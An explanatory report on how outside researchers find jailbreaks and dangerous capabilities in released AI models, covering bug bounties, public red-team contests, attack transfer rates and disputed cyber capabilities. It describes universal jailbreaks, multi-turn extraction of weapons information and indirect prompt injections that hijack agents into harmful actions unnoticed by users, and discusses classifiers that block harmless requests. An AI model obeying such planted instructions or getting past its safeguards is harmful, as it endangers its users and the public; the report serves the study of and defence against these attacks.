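# How outside researchers find jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities in released AI models

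## Jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and the outsiders who find them

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that with one reusable jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

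The three are external researchers, meaning people who test a released model without working for its developer. Developers red-team their own models before release, attacking them as an adversary would, and often invite a few outside groups to join in. After release, other people keep finding ways past the model's safeguards, and sometimes abilities that its developer had missed or underrated. Companies and governments act on these findings. One finding led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its launch.

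### Flaws, safeguards and jailbreaks

*Flaw* is the broadest term in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before any harm occurs. For example, a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine has a flaw, even if the patient notices in time.

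A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers combine several. They train the model to refuse, filter what goes in and what comes out, and restrict who gets access. They rely heavily on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as well. This safety margin, as the company calls it, makes it harder for a disguised harmful request to get through, but it also causes false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

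Jailbreaks differ mainly in reach. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic adds a "minor" kind, which gets a user into the safety margin or a little past it but not to the core harms. Organisations set different thresholds for "universal". FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets it at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all ten of its test questions. A prompt that got eight answers out of ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but fail OpenAI's challenge, so readers need to know the threshold to interpret a headline about a universal jailbreak.

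### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause serious harm if someone misused it, whether or not safeguards block it.

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a dangerous capability behind a safeguard that has held up well so far. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company offers the model as Fable 5.1 for general use, with blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers, with looser blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. Fable 5.1 launched with the biological safeguards of Fable 5. When FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 with a toolkit that recombines known techniques,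 it found no universal jailbreak in any domain. It estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Saying that a model "held" means only that it resisted the attacks people have tried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also held in FAR.AI's test, published on 29 July. On 3 August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

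A safeguard can also fail without giving an attacker anything useful. In the extreme case, a jailbroken model returns only what a search engine would have returned, and OpenAI (2026) excludes such results from its safety bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws. The bypass of Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers found comes close to this case. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. The capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available, was therefore almost nothing. However, this is Anthropic's finding about its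 own model, and US officials considered the bypass more serious at the time.

Many models fall in between. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits. But NIST, the US standards agency, also reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. FAR.AI's 99.4% for K3.1 Pro measures how badly a safeguard failed, and a separate test is needed to measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

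### Why flaws surface after release

Outsiders find jailbreaks partly because there are so many people looking. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak against one of its defences. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this result as a high point for defenders. Ten thousand people who each spend ten minutes trying to trick a chatbot put in about as many hours. 0DIN, a bounty programme that collects jailbreaks for many companies' models, says it has tens of thousands of researchers, and they bring specialisms that no single developer employs.

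Outside researchers' methods also improve, so a safeguard can become less effective even if nobody changes it. The UK institute developed a stronger automated method of searching for jailbreaks in February 2026, and in April the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

People also use AI models in ways nobody planned. Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that over a billion people use general-purpose AI, and that their uses and the associated risks keep changing. They may also be using different versions or modes of the same model, through different products. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Developers need to know which version someone used and how they accessed it before they can fix a problem.

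Connecting a model to outside tools can make its flaws more harmful. A chatbot that only answers questions can at worst give a harmful answer, but once a company gives it a browser and access to someone's accounts, text written by a stranger can hijack it into leaking that person's data or taking a harmful action. OpenAI's safety bounty covers this kind of hijacking, along with risks from MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The flaw may come from the combination of model and tools, which did not exist when the developer tested the model alone.

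Developers keep changing their safeguards. Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier in June. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields like virology and toxicology. That report appeared nine days after FAR.AI published its leaderboard, so the version of Fable 5 that FAR.AI had tested was already out of date in biology, one of the domains that matter most. Old jailbreaks can also keep working on newer models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it worked every time without any changes.

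### Who the outsiders are

Most outsiders have only the access that any customer has. Ordinary users are the largest group. They run into flaws while doing something else, and may have only a thumbs-down button to report them. Hobbyists look for flaws on purpose, often to build a reputation, and many post their jailbreaks on X. Customer-level access doesn't hinder outsiders much. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) describes a cybersecurity researcher who got past the new model's filters in under two days.

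Wanting to publish can make academics rush too. Longpre had heard from researchers who post a finding on Twitter before a rival can scoop them, and from others who hold back because they fear losing their accounts or a future job at the company. Academics can also ask broader questions than whether a particular model breaks. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports that a group at the Wharton School asked whether the persuasion tactics that sway people also sway models, and found signs that many do.

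Security firms sell protection, so a striking result also helps advertise their products. That is a reason to read their methods closely, but not to dismiss their results. Researchers at Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and drew out information on biological weapons, with success rates as high as 88%, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

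Bounty hunters work for money, and some programmes require them to apply. For its 2025 biology challenge, OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Outside researchers may also work for companies that have business ties to the developer. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service, belongs to Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, and builds competing models, so it was a customer, partner and rival when its researchers tested Fable 5.

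Government institutes have a public-safety mandate and often the closest access of any outsiders, including to unreleased models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) follows the UK institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, as it wears down a chatbot's safeguards with thousands of automated prompts. Anthropic says the British and American institutes developed universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences, and that it used these to improve its filters. Some groups fit more than one category. FAR.AI, for example, tests models for developers before launch and also publishes a ranking of those developers' safeguards.

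### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Much of the field's vocabulary, including "bounty" and "disclosure", comes from software security, where people have handled outsiders' reports for decades. The comparison has limits because a jailbreak works only some of the time, whereas most software bugs have a definite place in the code and appear whenever the right input arrives. This is why OpenAI pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the finder can reproduce the result in at least half of attempts.

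A jailbreak may also be called fixed when it still works occasionally, a standard that would not normally be accepted for a software bug. Anthropic says that its retrained classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few remaining answers lack the detail an attacker would need. If a filter blocked a more serious technique 99% of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a run of blocked requests may draw a developer's attention to the account.

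There is also no line of code to correct, because training data, rather than a programmer's logic, shape a model's behaviour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that flaws in such models are often harder to pin down but can be easy to exploit. The developer has to retrain something, which slightly changes what is allowed and blocked for everyone. After Anthropic's repair in June, the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one. Google says such repairs need long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Their argument is stronger when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can put a new filter in front of it. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can publish a safer version but cannot alter copies already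 downloaded. Software users who ignore a patch usually do so from neglect, but people who want a jailbroken model have a reason to keep the old version.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, point to the prevalence of jailbreaks that transfer between different companies' systems, and a guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described some that began on small open models and worked directly on frontier ones. When many software products share a faulty library, each vendor can check whether it uses that library, but an AI developer has to test a jailbreak on its own system to find out whether it works. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", and *Mind the Gap* (2024) lists the ownership of a vulnerability among the unresolved questions in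 AI security.

Finally, the parties may disagree about whether there is a flaw at all. If a flaw is whatever lets someone violate a policy, they need a written policy to settle the question, and often there isn't one. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Even where the rules are detailed, a recognised type of attack may not be accepted as a flaw. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, which at least gives a finder a basis for arguing that something is a flaw.

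### Three borderline cases

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. Leaking a prompt that the company means to keep secret is a flaw, and OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of exposed proprietary information. A leak isn't a violation if the company already publishes its system prompts. Either way, the leak is not a jailbreak because it gives nobody harmful help, though an attacker might learn from the prompt how to attempt one.

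A rude answer probably breaks a content policy, so it counts as a flaw under the broad definition in *FLARE-AI*. People who trick a chatbot into swearing commonly call the trick a jailbreak. OpenAI rightly puts the word in quotation marks when it rules out such reports, because the trick involves no dangerous capability and bypasses no safeguard against one.

The harmless request is the hardest of the three. Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to help debug a login page, a classifier blocks the request, and the programmer rewords it until it goes through. Technically this is a jailbreak, of the sort Anthropic calls minor, but the programmer got no harmful help, and the false positive is what deserves reporting. Anthropic classes Amazon's finding the same way, as routine defensive work that its safeguards had blocked out of caution. However, defenders and attackers both start by asking where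 a program is weak, and the wording doesn't show which of them is asking. Fable 5's classifiers were set to block the question in either case.

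## How many jailbreaks outsiders find, and how fast

Researchers express outsiders' success as a discovery rate, the number of successes divided by the effort behind them. They can count effort in attempts, hours or people, and the choice can change which tester ranks higher. Suppose one tester's script sends a thousand prompts in an hour and one works, while another tester spends eight hours on ten careful prompts and one works. The second tester's rate is a hundred times higher per attempt but eight times lower per hour. The rate per person depends heavily on who takes part, since a few skilled people tend to produce most of the successes.

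Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one jailbreak and can keep trying, so the hours needed to find one are the best guide to how well a safeguard deters them. The rate per attempt matters more to a company whose AI agent reads thousands of emails and web pages a day, any of which could contain an attack. The rate per participant is mainly useful to a developer for estimating what share of the people who try will succeed.

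### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Some of the most detailed early figures come from Anthropic's tests of safety classifiers that it trains to apply a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an invitation-only bounty for finding a single jailbreak that would make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, from university professors to newcomers. About 183 of them actively took part.

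The participants submitted 113 reports. None had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers with the full detail of an unguarded model's, no report had more than five. They estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000.

The prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the ten questions and only four contained answers to the hardest, so a different set of questions might have produced a different result. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a bug in its own setup that let through up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic doesn't count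 this against the classifiers, though an attacker could have used either kind of flaw.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. More than 339 people probably tried, because a chart in the post shows that 339 passed the first question. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline universal one. The four shared $55,000.

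The demo produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and the bounty produced none in 4,720. Luck could explain the difference, because testers who find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average will still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness those people were exploiting.

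### Later versions, up to 2026

Anthropic continued to pay invited testers. One round closed in May 2025 and its participants moved on to a new programme for Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive designs. It counts a jailbreak as a serious flaw if it draws answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

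| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

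The rate of serious flaws falls from the oldest design to the production version, but the counts are small. If the production version had been no better than the oldest design, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. Pooling the three newer designs gives firmer evidence of progress, with 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with marking schemes, and shifting the rewards towards universal jailbreaks.

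The time needed to find a flaw changed less evenly from one design to the next. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak against the oldest design, and 100 hours to find the only one against its successor. Serious flaws in the third design took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production version took 30. A skilled person can still find a serious flaw in about a working week, but this happens less often, with only one found in 1,736 hours of testing on the production version.

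Although the table lists zero for the third design, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people attack many developers' models at once. It also tests models privately for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and developers sponsor many of its prizes. It hid the models' names from participants in the late-2025 contest to limit bias. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that open models from Chinese developers often broke within minutes in the first contest, in September 2024. He said OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but clever testers could usually break them within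 about a day.

The later contests mostly test AI agents, which are models connected to outside tools. Many of the attacks are indirect prompt injections, instructions planted in a web page or email to hijack the agent that reads it. Hijacking an agent is a different problem from getting a chatbot to explain a weapon, so the success rates below cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers in March and April 2025. The contest included 22 models and offered $171,800 in prizes, and participants got every model to break its rules on every type of task they targeted. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a contest from late 2025 with 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make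 the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American institute CAISI, describes CAISI's part in publishing results from these contests. Gray Swan ran further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection AI. The newest figures, from November 2026, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

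| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The similar rates don't show that models stayed equally vulnerable over the 20 months, because the tasks, the models and the meaning of "attempt" all changed. Dziemian and colleagues counted chats after removing duplicates, while Gray Swan counted individual messages in November 2026. The unit counted can affect the success rate more than the model does. In the spring 2025 contest, the success rate was 12.7% when counted by user session, but *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports violations in 4% of chats for what seems to be the same set of attacks.

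In November 2026, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model, averaging 133 successful attempts each. A developer could truthfully report that 26% of participants succeeded or that 2.8% of attempts did.

Comparisons between models within a contest are more reliable because the participants and rules are the same. In late 2025, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2026, it ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. FAR.AI instead compares models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports a hundredfold spread across the four models tested.

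Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts and got a nearly straight line for every model, so attackers kept succeeding at about the same rate even against the strongest ones. The lines would have flattened if attackers had been using up a small stock of flaws. But they could reuse a working approach in a new scenario, which would also keep a line straight. They also had unusual advantages: they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

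Fredrikson also told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer in the original contests was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical skill. The community still has about 15,000 members, and Gray Swan says it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. In October 2026 the company launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes. If good testers leave, they will report fewer flaws, and the models will look safer than they are.

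### How well jailbreaks carry over

An attack that works on one model often works on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and ran them against all 13 models and two more. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B.

Attacks carried over much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. The spring 2025 contest showed the same pattern, and its organisers found that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. The transfer from small open models to frontier ones described on CyberScoop therefore looks like an exception, at least among attacks on agents. A flaw in the best-defended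 model is the most useful to an attacker because it probably works on many other models.

Some attacks work across many scenarios and models with almost no changes. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. But an attack that succeeded once may fail when someone repeats it on the same model. For the Claude and GPT families, repeats worked at least half the time.

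Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of jailbreaks against each new release, and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before the test was over.

The steep fall is encouraging, but 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it gains when customers worry about old jailbreaks. It also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, which may have changed between releases. The counts also don't measure severity, and 11 jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons would be far worse than 91 that produce insults.

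Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed a researcher's claim on X that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards again within two days of the model's return in July. The article describes the story as online rumour, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the new defences failed.

### Does outside testing make models safer?

The argument that outside testing makes AI models safer assumes that testers find the flaws attackers would find, that fixes last, that each fix also blocks related attacks, and that new models don't bring back old flaws. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that jailbreaks become rarer but don't run out when a developer keeps improving its safeguards.

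**Testers may find some of the same jailbreaks as attackers.** Fixing reported jailbreaks protects people only if attackers would have used some of them. The contests show some overlap between people working separately. Of the five most widely effective groups of attacks in late 2025, one had nine contributors. The other four each came from a single person, and the organisers might have missed them without those four people. The experts who beat Anthropic's third design also found jailbreaks that a paid bounty had not. These contests offer only hints about how often people find the same jailbreak, whereas software researchers have directly measured how often two people discover the same flaw.

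Testers and attackers also have different incentives and information. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants earned a payout once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. A criminal would want the remaining detail, but few criminals get the help that Anthropic gave its testers. Anthropic told the testers how the defence worked and which of their answers had passed.

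These tests give little direct evidence on whether fixes last, because their organisers did not repair a model and then retry the same attacks months later. Checking a fix also takes several attempts. If an unfixed jailbreak works half the time, one failure is weak evidence that the developer has fixed it, but five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A fix can also weaken if the developer later loosens the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter.

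A developer that blocked only the exact wording of each reported jailbreak would never catch up. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved classifier on thousands of machine-generated jailbreaks, including kinds they had kept out of its training. Claude refused 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifier. This is good evidence that the classifier blocks more than the examples it learned from. However, Anthropic made both the attacks and the classifier, and a fixed set of attacks can't adapt as a person would.

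People adapted to Anthropic's older filter, and further testing found two classes of attack that could evade it. Anthropic then changed the filter to judge each answer together with the question, and the rate of serious flaws fell by about half. This is a more general fix than adding the reported prompts to a blocklist. The new filter cost about 50% more to run until later designs reduced the cost.

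Old jailbreaks can work on new models. All three Claude models that 0DIN tested were vulnerable to jailbreaks already in its catalogue. Attacks from the spring 2025 contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, neither of which was in the contest, and the old DeepSeek jailbreak worked on that company's newer model. In many such cases, nobody has shown that the developer ever fixed the flaw, so it may have persisted rather than returned.

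For some developers, the evidence better supports the weaker claim that new models resist more of the old attacks. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Greater ability alone doesn't make a model more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than ability.

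Improvements in safeguards may not be due to outsiders. OpenAI used its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). A drop in successful attacks on such a model could come from that work, from outside reports or from both. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that its contestants used on their models. To measure how much those attacks help, a developer could train one version of a model with them and one without, then have new testers attack both.

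## Dangerous capabilities discovered after release

A tester can usually see at once that a jailbreak worked, because the model gives an answer it was supposed to refuse. Dangerous capabilities are harder to test for. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may only have needed better instructions. Researchers use the term *elicitation gap* for the difference between what a model did in its developer's tests and what it can do with better prompting, tools, further training or more computing time.

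Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told a conference in October 2026 that a better harness (the software that turns a model into an agent) could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A developer that tests with a basic harness can therefore underrate its model even if it runs the tests correctly.

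Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, can also bring out an ability that the model rarely showed. It can be hard to tell whether the training uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one, for example when someone trains a model on thousands of laboratory protocols. A safety assessment should count the result in either case if an attacker could afford the extra training.

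Outside testers may find greater or lesser capabilities than the developer did, depending on how much effort they can put in. Those with a small budget, or with access only to the safeguarded version of a model, may get lower scores than the developer, so a low outside score is weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

### How repeated attempts raise a score

Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 56%. The result changes if the 5% is an average across tasks, with a 10% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest.

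| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if each has a 5% chance | Tasks solved if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 16 | 56% | 41% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

A test with one attempt per task can give the same score to a model that would eventually solve nearly every task and a model that would never solve more than half. Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. That is easy with a software exploit, which either works or doesn't, but someone with 16 different recipes for a toxin has no similarly quick way to check which ones work.

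Evaluators score repeated attempts differently. The UK AI Security Institute reports the average success rate of single attempts on its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI runs each of its own exercises 16 times and reports the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 5% by the institute's method and about 46% by OpenAI's.

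Testers can miss a capability even after a dozen attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested failed all ten. But a model that succeeds 20% of the time on average would fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time.

Evaluators often don't have time to try all their ideas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected the model could do better "with more elicitation effort".

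### How outsiders reassessed Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software. By 20 May some people in cybersecurity thought the alarm was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

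In June the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper separates two skills that the debate had often treated as one. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, and exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working attack.

To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

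Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. Epoch AI found two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Glasswing's members received. On several benchmarks, strong models also scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

Epoch AI ran none of these benchmarks for the review, and some of the results come from developers testing their own models. One of the larger jumps was on a benchmark that Anthropic built, where Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability tested. However, there was also a large jump on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

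In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though this may be a single jump rather than a new pace.

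The evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. A much better model would produce such a spike, but so would spending much more on older models, and Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. Separating the two explanations would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

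Two smaller pieces of evidence point towards spending. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found them unaided. Mythos Preview also reported five problems in curl, a heavily audited code library, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. However, the maintainers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

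Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. That is a smaller claim than Anthropic's. The advantage could still make a practical difference, because the people who have to check the reports have limited time.

### Capabilities that rival models already have

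In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI's headline comparison was with the standard GPT-5.5, so the tests don't directly contradict it, but they raise the question of how much a discovery about one model matters when a competitor's model can do the same.

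A dangerous capability in a newly released model adds very little for an attacker who can already use a competitor's model with the same capability. Evaluators therefore need to run the same tasks on rival models, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5, and check who has access to those models. Companies and governments were pressing for access to both Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, so a criminal could not simply have switched from one to the other. A capability that two companies keep behind access controls remains scarce until someone releases a model that has it as a free download.

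### Open-weight models

Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that this was already happening. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

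"Moot" is too strong if the open models are months behind. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it said the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Kimi K3 also trailed the best US models in the American and British tests. Defenders can use a few months' delay to patch their software if they know what is coming.

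K3 averaged 17 steps in the 32-step simulated attack. A model could get that average by stalling at step 17 every time, or by completing the whole attack in one run out of three and stalling at around step 9 or 10 in the others. The second case is much more dangerous, so evaluators should report how often a model finishes as well as how far it gets.

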